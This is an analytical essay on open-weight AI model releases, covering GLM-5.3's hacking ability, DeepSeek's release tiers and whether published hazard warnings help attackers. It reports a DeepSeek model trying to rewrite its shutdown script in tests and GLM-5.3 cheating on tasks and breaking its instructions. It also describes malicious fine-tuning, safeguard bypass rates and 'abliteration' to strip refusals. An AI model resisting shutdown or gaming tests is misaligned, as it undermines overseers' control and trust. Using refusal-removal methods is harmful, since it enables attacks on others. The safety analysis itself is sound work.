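BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, released BLOOM in July 2022. The model had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages. Anyone could download it under a Responsible AI Licence, which forbade uses such as giving medical advice and spreading false information to harm others.

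BLOOM's developers disclosed much the same faults as Meta had for OPT. They warned that the model might produce stereotypes, abusive or sexual text, personal information and false statements presented as fact, and they ruled out its use in high-stakes decisions. Researchers went on to build on BLOOM, and one result was BLOOMZ, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions in many languages.

There seems to be no prominent report of anyone using BLOOM to cause serious harm. The model's size and quality are simpler explanations for this than its licence. The full version takes up about 350 gigabytes at ordinary precision, compared with 4 for the compressed LLaMA on Willison's laptop. Touvron and colleagues judged that BLOOM, OPT and other models trained on public data were not competitive with the best models of the time. A spammer in late 2022 had easier options. BLOOM also came in smaller sizes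 that could run on ordinary machines, but they were weaker still.

### The cases compared

| Release | Faults admitted | Gate on the weights | How long it held | Documented benefit | Documented harm | Was it the harm disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | Stereotypes, abusive text, false statements | None; licence forbids listed uses | Not applicable | Multilingual research and derivatives such as BLOOMZ | No prominent case | Not applicable |
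| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Cultural bias, adult training images, possible impersonation and unwanted sexual content | Research access, then public | At most 12 days | Local image generation, tools such as ControlNet | Sexual fakes of real people, child abuse images | Partly; the abuse images in the data were not disclosed |
| Galactica, November 2022 | Invented text, bias towards popular papers | Apparently none; non-commercial licence | Not applicable; demo lasted 2 days | Little recorded | Convincing false science, mostly found by people testing the demo | Yes, except for the blocked topics |
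| LLaMA, February 2023 | Toxicity, stereotypes, false statements | Case-by-case approval | 7 days | Cheap local models, derivatives, safety research | Automated dating-app chat; attacks on other models developed partly with a derivative | Mostly no |
| Alpaca, March 2023 | Invented facts, toxicity, inadequate safety measures | Team withheld weights but published recipe and data | Others soon made their own versions; demo lasted 8 days | A cheap method for fine-tuning | Wrong and troubling answers in the demo | Yes |

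Developers' disclosures were most accurate about faults that appear when someone uses a model in good faith, such as invented facts, because developers could find these by running the model themselves. The disclosures were less accurate about harms that depended on what other people would do with the weights, although the Stable Diffusion model card did list impersonation as a possible misuse.

### Weights, warnings and failed gates

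A harm that follows one of these releases could have come from the availability of the weights, the developer's disclosure of the hazard, or a failure of the gate. Stable Diffusion provides the clearest evidence about the weights. Offenders could run the model in private, delete its filter and fine-tune it, whereas the operator of a hosted service could have watched for all of that. They didn't need a model card to know that an image generator trained on pictures from the web could produce sexual images.

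There is no documented case of someone using the developer's list of faults from any of these releases to cause harm. The listed faults were also easy to find without the list. Scientists found Galactica's fabrications within hours by asking it about their own fields. Alpaca's published training recipe, rather than its list of faults, helped others build a model with few safeguards. A developer can publish a full account of a model's faults without explaining how to reproduce the model.

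However, this is weak evidence that disclosure is harmless, because the developers of all five models disclosed faults. To measure the effect of disclosure, one would need to compare how people misused one of these models with how they misused a similar model released in the same way without a warning. The disclosed faults were also mostly mild. None of the five models came with a warning that it was unusually good at hacking, so these releases can't show what attackers would do with that information.

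The LLaMA leak gave unapproved people a head start of a few months, and perhaps longer with the larger sizes, before comparable models became widely available. In May 2023, two months after the leak, the company MosaicML released MPT-7B for commercial use and rated it about equal to the smallest LLaMA. In July, Meta offered Llama 2 to almost everyone. The leak may also have sped up these releases by showing how much demand there was, which would make its effects larger than the head start, but nobody has shown that it did.

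The failed gate explains even less of the abuse of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI intended to publish the weights anyway, so a secure research stage would have delayed the abuse by days or weeks. There is little recorded misuse of either BLOOM, which never had a gate, or OPT-175B, whose gate apparently held. If gates were the main influence on harm, BLOOM should have been misused more than OPT-175B. But both models were large, expensive to run and soon outclassed, so they may have attracted few people who wanted to do harm.

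The comparison is also distorted because some harms are easier to record than others. Charities look for abuse images and can count them, and people can recognise a fake picture of a celebrity. A fraudulent message written with LLaMA or OPT carries no sign of its origin. The faults of Galactica and Alpaca became public because anyone could try the demos and post a screenshot. A blank in the table for BLOOM could therefore mean that little happened or that nobody could see it.

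The five releases differ in size, quality, purpose and kind of output, so comparing them cannot isolate one cause. Tracing how each harm came about is more informative. It points strongly to the downloadable weights as the cause of the abuse images. It points to the models' own faults as the cause of the errors in the two withdrawn demos, which people used through a website without downloading anything. For text, other models were usually available by the time anyone looked for misuse, so even a confirmed case of fraud with LLaMA would not show whether the same person would have used another model instead.

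## Announcing a dangerous capability before releasing the weights

Most of the faults developers disclosed in 2022 and 2023 were things their models did badly, but a developer can also warn that a model does something dangerous too well, and withhold the weights while people investigate. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Z.ai did it with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Between those releases, developers learned to measure the dangers they were warning about, though they still disagree about what to compare a model's results with.

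### GPT-2 and the nine-month release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the text of eight million web pages. GPT-2 could write several paragraphs that a reader might mistake for human writing. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It therefore published a paper and a much smaller version, with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. The company described this as an experiment in responsible disclosure.

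Some researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. Others complained that they couldn't check the warning without the model.

OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November. In the meantime, it shared the larger versions with outside researchers under a legal agreement. A group at Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and one at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's output.

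The Cornell group asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the models out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote in November that the small difference between the last two scores made it more inclined to release the full model. The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for a chosen ideology. OpenAI's own detection program recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

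That last finding doesn't show that the delay prevented anything, because misuse would have been as hard to trace as with OPT, and the danger may have been modest from the start. OpenAI also didn't fully control the timing. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The delay did produce research on persuasion, extremism and detection that OpenAI could use in its decision, but when OpenAI issued its warning in February, nobody had measured how much GPT-2 would help a propagandist.

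### From toxicity scores to tests of dangerous capability

Meta's disclosures for OPT-175B and LLaMA contained many more measurements than OpenAI's first warning about GPT-2, but these covered toxicity, stereotypes and false statements. Before a release, leading developers now mostly test whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computers. Companies committed to such tests in frontier safety policies, which became common after an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhang describes these policies as if-then promises. If a model passes a stated threshold in some area of risk, the company must take a stated precaution, such as limiting access to verified users. Laws in California and the European Union now require some documentation as well.

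Developers use three main methods to test a model for dangerous capabilities. In automated assessments, the model answers a fixed set of questions or tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of it. In human uplift trials, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

A developer can measure toxicity by testing the model as it will be released, because ordinary users will use it in that form. For dangerous capability in an open-weight model, the developer has to estimate what the model could do after an attacker has modified it. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons may score close to zero on a test and still be capable of answering them, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

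A low score is also harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found a good way to bring it out. Anthropic keeps its weights and can test a model for as long as it likes. Even so, according to Zhang, in February 2026 the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that a clear answer about the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

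### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Attackers can remove a model's refusals, so before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it for biology and hacking as an attacker might. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes this malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating a threat and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever succeeds. They let the model browse the web while it worked. For hacking, they trained it in a programming environment on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

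They then compared the results with those of other open-weight models and of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its High level in both areas. The maliciously trained gpt-oss did worse than o3. Compared with the open models, it showed at most a marginal gain in biology.

The two results support different claims, and a model could pass either test and fail the other. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 to estimate how dangerous gpt-oss was against a threshold the company had set beforehand. The comparison with open models estimated its marginal risk, meaning the risk it added to that of models already available.

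Zhang reports that on biology questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well. The best models, open and closed, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss was therefore small partly because other developers had already released models that did very well on the same questions. However, answering multiple-choice or written questions is easier than making a pathogen, and access to a model that scores near an expert's level does not make a novice an expert.

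The study gives a reasonable estimate of what a skilled attacker could have done in August 2025, since few attackers have OpenAI's staff or computers. It can't set a limit on what people will do with gpt-oss later, because the weights will still be available when better training methods and tools arrive.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, followed a similar approach when it released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the company published on 31 July that year, describes internal tests, external tests and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities.

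The internal tests had three parts. The first covered weapons and hacking, and checked both what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second used direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the models could use software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and using text, images and sound. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The results in all three parts were similar to those of other open-weight models.

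Four outside organisations had access to the model before its release. Scale AI looked for breaches of the rules the company had set for the model's behaviour. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including those about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell it was being tested.

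Thinking Machines Lab concluded from this work that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. The company also considered features that a comparison of scores could miss. A model no more capable than its rivals might still make a dangerous ability easier to use because it accepts images and sound, is easier to customise, or reaches more people. This approach assesses marginal risk better than a test ranking does, though judging how much easier a feature makes an attack requires more guesswork than comparing scores.

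The company had an easier decision than Z.ai would face two weeks later. It said its models were not among the most capable, so it could rely on comparing them with existing models. For stronger models it proposed a staged release, beginning with a monitored API, fine-tuning on the developer's own computers, or access for vetted defenders. It also hopes to find out whether developers can reduce a model's dangerous knowledge, for example by filtering the training data, without making the model less capable in general. It calls this an open research question.

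### Z.ai's warning about GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected. The company planned to withhold the weights for about two weeks while it ran further tests and strengthened the safeguards.

Axios reported that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai called this ability "emergent", which could suggest that it appeared by accident. Both accounts can be true if Z.ai was trying to improve the model's hacking and succeeded sooner than it planned, though the company would still have had some choice in whether the model developed the ability.

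The *GLM-5.3* model card reports three hacking tests. In CyberGym, the model must produce an input that triggers a known flaw in real software. ExploitGym and ExploitBench measure progress towards a working attack. The table below compares Z.ai's new model with its previous one and with two American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
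|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, share of 1,507 tasks | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench, average score on 41 tasks | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

News reports concentrated on the 84.5 per cent, which put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of the American models. The lead over Fable 5 amounts to about 11 tasks. Z.ai ran each task once, and with that many tasks chance alone could move a score by nearly two points in either direction, so the three leading models were roughly level. (Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, attributed the Anthropic scores to Mythos 5, but the card lists them under Fable 5.)

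The other two rows are more informative about the danger. GLM-5.3 solved over three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2 and more than doubled its ExploitBench score, but it was still far behind the American models on both. The CyberGym score alone would make GLM-5.3 seem closer to the American models than it was, and its improvement over GLM-5.2 seem smaller.

None of these scores measures how many new flaws a model would find in ordinary software. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by noze, points out that CyberGym doesn't measure discovery, and that when the benchmark's creators looked for unknown flaws, 759 crashes yielded only nine confirmed flaws after manual checking. Attackers and defenders would both have to do that checking too.

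### Two weeks with selected partners

While Z.ai delayed releasing the weights, people could already use GLM-5.3 through its API, its subscription for programmers and its coding tool, according to SemiAnalysis (2026). KrASIA reported that Z.ai initially limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users, under a programme it called trusted access.

DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary access restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai could restrict access only until it published the weights. The company acknowledged that it would then have no control over how people altered or used the model.

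Accounts differ on whether the weights were released on 25 or 28 August. The later date would be exactly two weeks after the warning, but the model card doesn't give a release date. A smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, has 320 billion parameters and was released under the permissive MIT licence. The full model has 753 billion parameters. Its Hugging Face page later showed 410,074 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Even at one byte per parameter, the full model would need about 750 gigabytes of memory, which is too much for a home computer but available on rented servers.

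It is hard to tell what the two weeks achieved. Z.ai had promised more security checks and stronger safeguards, but the model card does not report what the partners found, what the company changed or whether the changes survive fine-tuning. It has no section on risks. It does describe the hacking tests in detail, including the time limits, the number of attempts and the steps taken to stop the model from cheating. Another laboratory could repeat the tests, but a company considering GLM-5.3 would learn nothing from the card about when the model refuses harmful requests.

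A delay is more useful if partners spend it finding and repairing flaws in widely used software, because the repairs would protect people whatever happened to the model. New filters and refusal training do little once people have the weights. Two weeks is short for finding and repairing flaws, since Solaiman allowed longer for research alone and organisations often need more than two weeks to install a repair.

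The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the previous model, GLM-5.2, in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards and security mixed. The summary by NIST (2026), the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, added that the model might resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models, though people who run it themselves can still get around its safeguards.

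These findings about GLM-5.2 are also relevant to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built on the same base model. Every improvement came from post-training, the further training that follows the initial stage of learning from text. So people had been able to download the starting point for GLM-5.3's hacking ability since June, and in principle someone with enough money and skill could have trained GLM-5.2 to a similar level without waiting for Z.ai. This somewhat reduces the marginal risk of GLM-5.3, at least for well-funded attackers. Anyone who judged GLM-5.2 by its scores in June would also have underestimated what its release made possible. OpenAI designed its worst-case tests to avoid this kind of mistake.

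On 17 August Greg Brockman, the president of Z.ai's competitor OpenAI, published a warning about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the best available. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments worry about open ones, but that doesn't make the warning wrong. Z.ai had commercial motives as well, because calling a model dangerously good at something also advertises it. However, KrASIA reported that Z.ai's shares fell 3.6 per cent on the day of the announcement.

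### What defenders gained

Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders. Axios reported the company's claim that GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. They included flaws in Linux, the operating system that most servers use, and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers.

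Those are real benefits if the flaws get repaired, but Z.ai could have found the flaws and run the scans on its own computers without releasing the weights.

Hugging Face provided a better example of what defenders can do with weights. While investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models, it found that safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping, so it turned to GLM-5.2. Investigators often have to handle the attacker's code, which a cautious model may refuse to process, and they may not want to send confidential records to another company. A model that runs on their own machines solves both problems. But GLM-5.2 is the older model, so the case doesn't show how much defenders gained from GLM-5.3.

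Attackers get the same tool as defenders, and Zhang explains that they may benefit more from it, at least at first, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works while a defender has to protect everything. Defenders also need to trust an AI tool before they let it change an important system, whereas an attacker can fail many times. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking AI would favour attackers in the short term. How long any such advantage lasts depends largely on how quickly people install fixes. Whether Z.ai's published warning gave attackers useful information is a separate question from whether the weights did.

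### DeepSeek's three tiers

Z.ai decided what to do about GLM-5.3 after it already had the model. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made the R1 model, published rules that set out in advance how it will make such decisions. Its 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* reaffirms the company's commitment to open weights but sets conditions on releasing them. DeepSeek will approve hosted services and downloadable weights separately, so it may offer a model through its website without ever releasing the weights.

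The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself. In each area, DeepSeek will compare a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that each area gets its own classification. A model with ordinary overall scores could therefore face restrictions if it is unusually good at hacking.

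| Tier | How the model compares in one area of risk | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce risk, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Committee approval and a red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

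DeepSeek's red lines are levels of danger it considers unacceptable regardless of what other models can do. The company will not release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable.

DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release without the filters that it runs on its own servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, an organisation that studies AI safety, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12 per cent of tests with the filters on and 40 per cent with them off. The higher figure is the relevant one for someone who downloads the weights. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation itself, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

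In the policy, DeepSeek also promises that every model card will state which risks the company evaluated, summarise the results and explain why it decided to release the model. The GLM-5.3 card lacks this information.

The policy is weaker on licensing. DeepSeek says that its licences and acceptable use terms will cover the harms it has identified, but it has released most of its weights under the MIT licence, which does not restrict harmful uses. To cover those harms, DeepSeek would have to change the licence or add separate terms, which could conflict with the licence, as Alibaba's terms can.

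The second weakness is that DeepSeek judges itself. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve any L2 or L3 release of weights. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee's members come from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts joining when necessary. The people who test a model must be independent of those who manage its release, which should help. But the policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins. As 刘 observes, nobody yet knows how strictly companies will follow their own rules when safety and profit conflict.

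### How the accepted level can rise

OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and DeepSeek all ask, in part, how a new model compares with those already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that small increases in risk can add up. If developers agree that each new model may add at most *d* to the existing risk, *n* releases can raise the total risk by as much as *n* × *d* without anyone breaking the rule.

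GPT-2 is a small early example of how the choice of baseline can make a release look like a minor step. OpenAI took comfort that the full model scored only 0.19 points higher for credibility than the 774-million-parameter version, but OpenAI had itself released that version less than three months earlier. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the version released in May.

DeepSeek's lowest tier has the same weakness. Suppose, for simplicity, that the company classified hacking ability by ExploitBench alone and had a model that scored 50. At the start of August 2026, that model would have scored well above GLM-5.2, at 24.4, and above every other open-weight model in Z.ai's comparison. DeepSeek would have put it in L2, with a red-line analysis and a committee vote. By September, Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4, and that decision would have moved DeepSeek's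 model down to L1. If all developers followed this rule, the one most willing to take risks would set the standard for the rest.

The upper boundary also moves as closed models improve, so a level of ability that once counted as L3 becomes L2, even if the world is no better prepared for it.

L1 may also miss models that are slightly weaker but much easier to run. A model that came close to GLM-5.3 at hacking but fitted on a laptop would rank below the strongest open-weight model, yet far more people could use it. Comparing scores would miss this risk, but considering accessibility, as Thinking Machines Lab does, would catch it.

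A more basic difficulty, according to Zhang, is that developers often can't agree on what to compare a model with. The baseline might or might not include leaked models, models that need expensive computers, or closed models, which a company can monitor. Developers choose their own baselines, and each has a reason to pick one that makes its model look ordinary.

Defenders of the marginal risk test reasonably reply that a developer can change only its own decision, and that withholding a model that adds no new risk deprives honest users of its benefits. Anyone alarmed by the total risk should object to the releases that raised it, which a marginal test should flag. A rule that ignored existing models would forbid harmless releases while the dangerous weights stayed in circulation.

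The acceptable level can also rise for good reasons, as organisations repair their software, build better detection tools and learn how attackers use AI. Thinking Machines Lab argues that these improvements may make a model that is too risky to release today safer to release later. If defences improved as fast as models did, a series of small increases could leave people no worse off.

But a developer who relies on that argument needs evidence about defences, which comparing models doesn't provide. The first part of the reply is strongest when a new model adds nothing to what is already available. It is weaker for a release such as gpt-oss, which OpenAI thought might add slightly in biology, and weaker still for GLM-5.3, which more than doubled its predecessor's score on a test of exploitation. Small additions are also the hardest to detect, because they can be smaller than the test's error.

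A developer can keep the useful part of the marginal test and add a limit that doesn't change when someone else releases a model. OpenAI's High level was such a limit for gpt-oss, although OpenAI set it and can change it. DeepSeek has red lines, and 程 reports that it will record each model's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk. Developers could also compare every new model with the open-weight models available on a fixed date, such as a year earlier, so that a series of small increases would show up as a large one.

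DeepSeek's policy requires the red-line analysis only for L2 and L3 models. L1 models are exempt on the assumption that any model weaker than one already in circulation is acceptable to release. That assumption holds only if the stronger model was safe to release, and another company may have released it without applying any red line.

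## Whether a published warning helps attackers

DeepSeek has promised that its model cards will list the risks it evaluated and summarise the results, but attackers can read these cards too. Someone who wants to break into computers has many models to choose from and little idea which are good at it. In August 2026, that person could learn from Z.ai's announcement that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking, compare its scores with those of its rivals, and see that the weights would be free to download about two weeks later.

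### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea whose details a well-prepared person can work out alone. People can also create an attention hazard merely by pointing to an especially potent option, even if it is already public.

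A developer's warning is mostly what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. He reasons that an adversary must search through countless ways to do harm, and that people who discuss their own worst vulnerabilities shorten the search. An attacker who reads a hazard disclosure learns which model to download and which of its suspected faults are real. The disclosure is also more credible than a forum rumour, because the developer has tested the model at length and usually has reasons to play down its faults.

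The worry grows as disclosures get better, because a card with precise failure rates would help an attacker as well as an honest user.

Saying nothing also carries a risk, because clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, as Bostrom points out. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. If Z.ai had held back the weights of GLM-5.3 without explaining why, people would have guessed the reason.

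### The comparison with software flaws

People who find flaws in software tend to publish them, usually after giving the vendor time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether AI researchers could justify publication in the same way. They argue that publishing information helps attackers only if they can use it and would not have got it otherwise. Publishing helps defenders if the information is new to them, a good defence exists, and they can spread that defence at a reasonable cost.

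Disclosing software flaws does well on this test. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install patches automatically. Attackers also find many flaws themselves, so secrecy protects users less than one might expect.

Released weights do badly on the last part of the test, because the developer can train a corrected version but nobody can update every copy of the old one. Seger and colleagues add that malicious users have an incentive to keep the flawed version. Shevlane and Dafoe's example from locksmithing might be a closer comparison. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. There was no simple remedy short of replacing each building's whole lock system, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

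A warning without a patch can still be useful if it tells people how to protect themselves. In September 2026 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, published a notice about a function for loading models from Hugging Face. An attacker could use the function to write malicious files to a user's computer even if the user declined to trust the model. CERT/CC had no patch, but it advised people not to use the function on untrusted models and to check or clear the folder where the files would be. Similarly, a company that reads about a model's toxic output can add a filter or choose another model.

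When a model has a dangerous capability, most of the people who need protection run software it could attack and don't use the model themselves. They can protect themselves by repairing that software, so the speed of software patches again counts in favour of disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe consider digital systems the easiest to repair at scale and social habits much harder. They describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. No patch can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. By this reasoning, a warning about hacking should help defenders more than one about scams or propaganda, at least while they have people to do the repairs. That may not last; *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from October that cyber first responders were strained.

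Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they were mainly considering research papers, code and models, which attackers can use directly and which give them much more help than a sentence in a model card would.

OpenAI borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security for its staged release of GPT-2, but reversed the practice. A security researcher keeps a flaw secret until it is fixed, whereas OpenAI announced the danger at once and withheld the model. Z.ai later did the same with GLM-5.3, though people could already use that model through Z.ai's own services. Announcing the danger first favours defenders, because they learn of it before attackers can run the model privately.

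### What attackers can find out for themselves

Anyone who has a model's weights can test it for a fault such as toxicity in minutes, and Zhang and colleagues admitted that prompts that elicit toxic text from OPT-175B were trivial to find. Omitting the fault from the model card would therefore have hindered few people who wanted toxic text, but it would have left a small company unaware of the problem if it planned to use the model in a product without testing it for abuse.

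Testing for hacking ability takes more money and skill, but other organisations do it and publish what they find. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out, and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, a team at Anthropic reported from its own tests that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the firm Irregular reported in October that GLM-5.3 had succeeded at multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, had broken its instructions.

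If Z.ai had said nothing, attackers would have learned much the same thing about a month later, and defenders would have had no notice before the release.

This reply is weaker for some attackers than for others. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to matter most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. The zone is fairly narrow if using the knowledge takes expertise, but wider for attack code that a novice can run. A model that builds a working attack by itself may also widen it. Such a novice wouldn't rent servers to run benchmarks on a model as large as GLM-5.3, but would probably hear about the model from the news or a forum before reading its model card.

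The reply also depends on someone outside the laboratory testing the model. Governments and competitors examined GLM-5.3 because it was among the best open-weight models. If a small laboratory fine-tunes a model for a dangerous speciality, the model card may be the only public sign of the ability, and a warning there could help an attacker significantly.

### A worked balance

As far as security goes, a warning is worth publishing if the users who act on it avoid more harm than the attackers who needed it add:

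net benefit = (*U* × *a* × *h*) − (*T* × *c* × *d*)

*U* is the number of organisations exposed to the hazard, *a* is the share that act on the warning, and *h* is the harm each of them avoids. *T* is the number of would-be attackers, *c* is the share who would not have found the fault without the warning, and *d* is the extra harm each of those attackers does. All the figures in the table are invented.

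| | Toxicity fault | Hacking capability |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed organisations (*U*) | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Share that act on the warning (*a*) | 5% | 10% |
| Harm each avoids (*h*) | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| **Harm avoided** | **$200,000** | **$6 million** |
| Would-be attackers (*T*) | 500 | 200 |
| Share who needed the warning (*c*) | 2% | 1% |
| Extra harm each does (*d*) | $5,000 | $2 million |
| **Harm added** | **$50,000** | **$4 million** |
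| **Net benefit** | **$150,000** | **$2 million** |

In the toxicity example, the exposed organisations are companies thinking of using the model in a public chatbot. The share of attackers who needed the warning would have to reach 8 per cent to cancel the benefit, which is unlikely for a fault that anyone can find in minutes. The share of companies that act on the warning is more doubtful, and nobody has measured it in practice. If only 1 per cent did, the harm avoided would fall to $40,000 and the warning would do slightly more harm than good. A developer can probably raise this share by writing a clear card and making sure that people see it.

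In the hacking example, the exposed organisations run software that the model could attack, and they act by repairing it sooner. The result depends on the share of attackers who needed the warning. If that share rose from 1 per cent to 2, the number of such groups would rise from two to four, the added harm would rise to $8 million, and the net benefit of $2 million would become a net loss of $2 million. Each extra group cancels out the savings of 40 organisations. No developer can estimate the share to within a percentage point, so this calculation can't show whether publishing the warning does more good than harm. A developer can at least ask how easily attackers would have found the same information elsewhere.

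Shevlane and Dafoe would object to part of that question. They think researchers should not justify a publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing, because every group could say that. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. On this view, Z.ai could argue that attackers would have discovered a hazard through their own testing, but not that CAISI or Anthropic would have announced it. That makes the warning about hacking harder to justify and hardly affects the one about toxicity.

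Publishing a warning also has benefits. Other researchers may find a way to repair a fault once they know about it. And a company that expects to keep bad results secret has less reason to look for them.

### Naming, scoring and explaining a hazard

A developer can choose how much detail to publish about a hazard. It can name the hazard, give a score for it, or explain the method that brings it out.

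Attackers learn very little from a published hazard warning if the model is well known. Most people would already guess, for example, that a leading programming model can help with hacking. Naming the hazard, even without details, may be enough to prompt software maintainers to secure their code sooner.

A score lets people compare models, so a security team can judge how urgent the problem is and an attacker can choose the strongest model. The more detailed the score, the more both of them learn. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the German site KIberblick, highlights Z.ai's statement in the model card that the model improved most "further up the exploitation chain", that is, at turning a flaw into a working attack. This is more useful to any reader than a single total, but an attacker still has to get the model running, choose a target and carry out the attack. Anthropic's figure of 64 to 100 per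 cent is also useful to both sides, because a company learns that it can't rely on the safeguards and an attacker learns that it is worth trying to get past them.

Publishing a method, such as the exact prompts that defeated a safeguard or a recipe for removing refusals, saves attackers the work of finding it themselves. The clearest example comes from academic research, not from a developer's warning. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues published a paper showing that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, and that models became much more willing to answer without it. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, the paper helped lay the foundations for "abliteration", a technique for removing refusals. People now offer tools, such as Heretic, that remove the safeguards from mainstream models.

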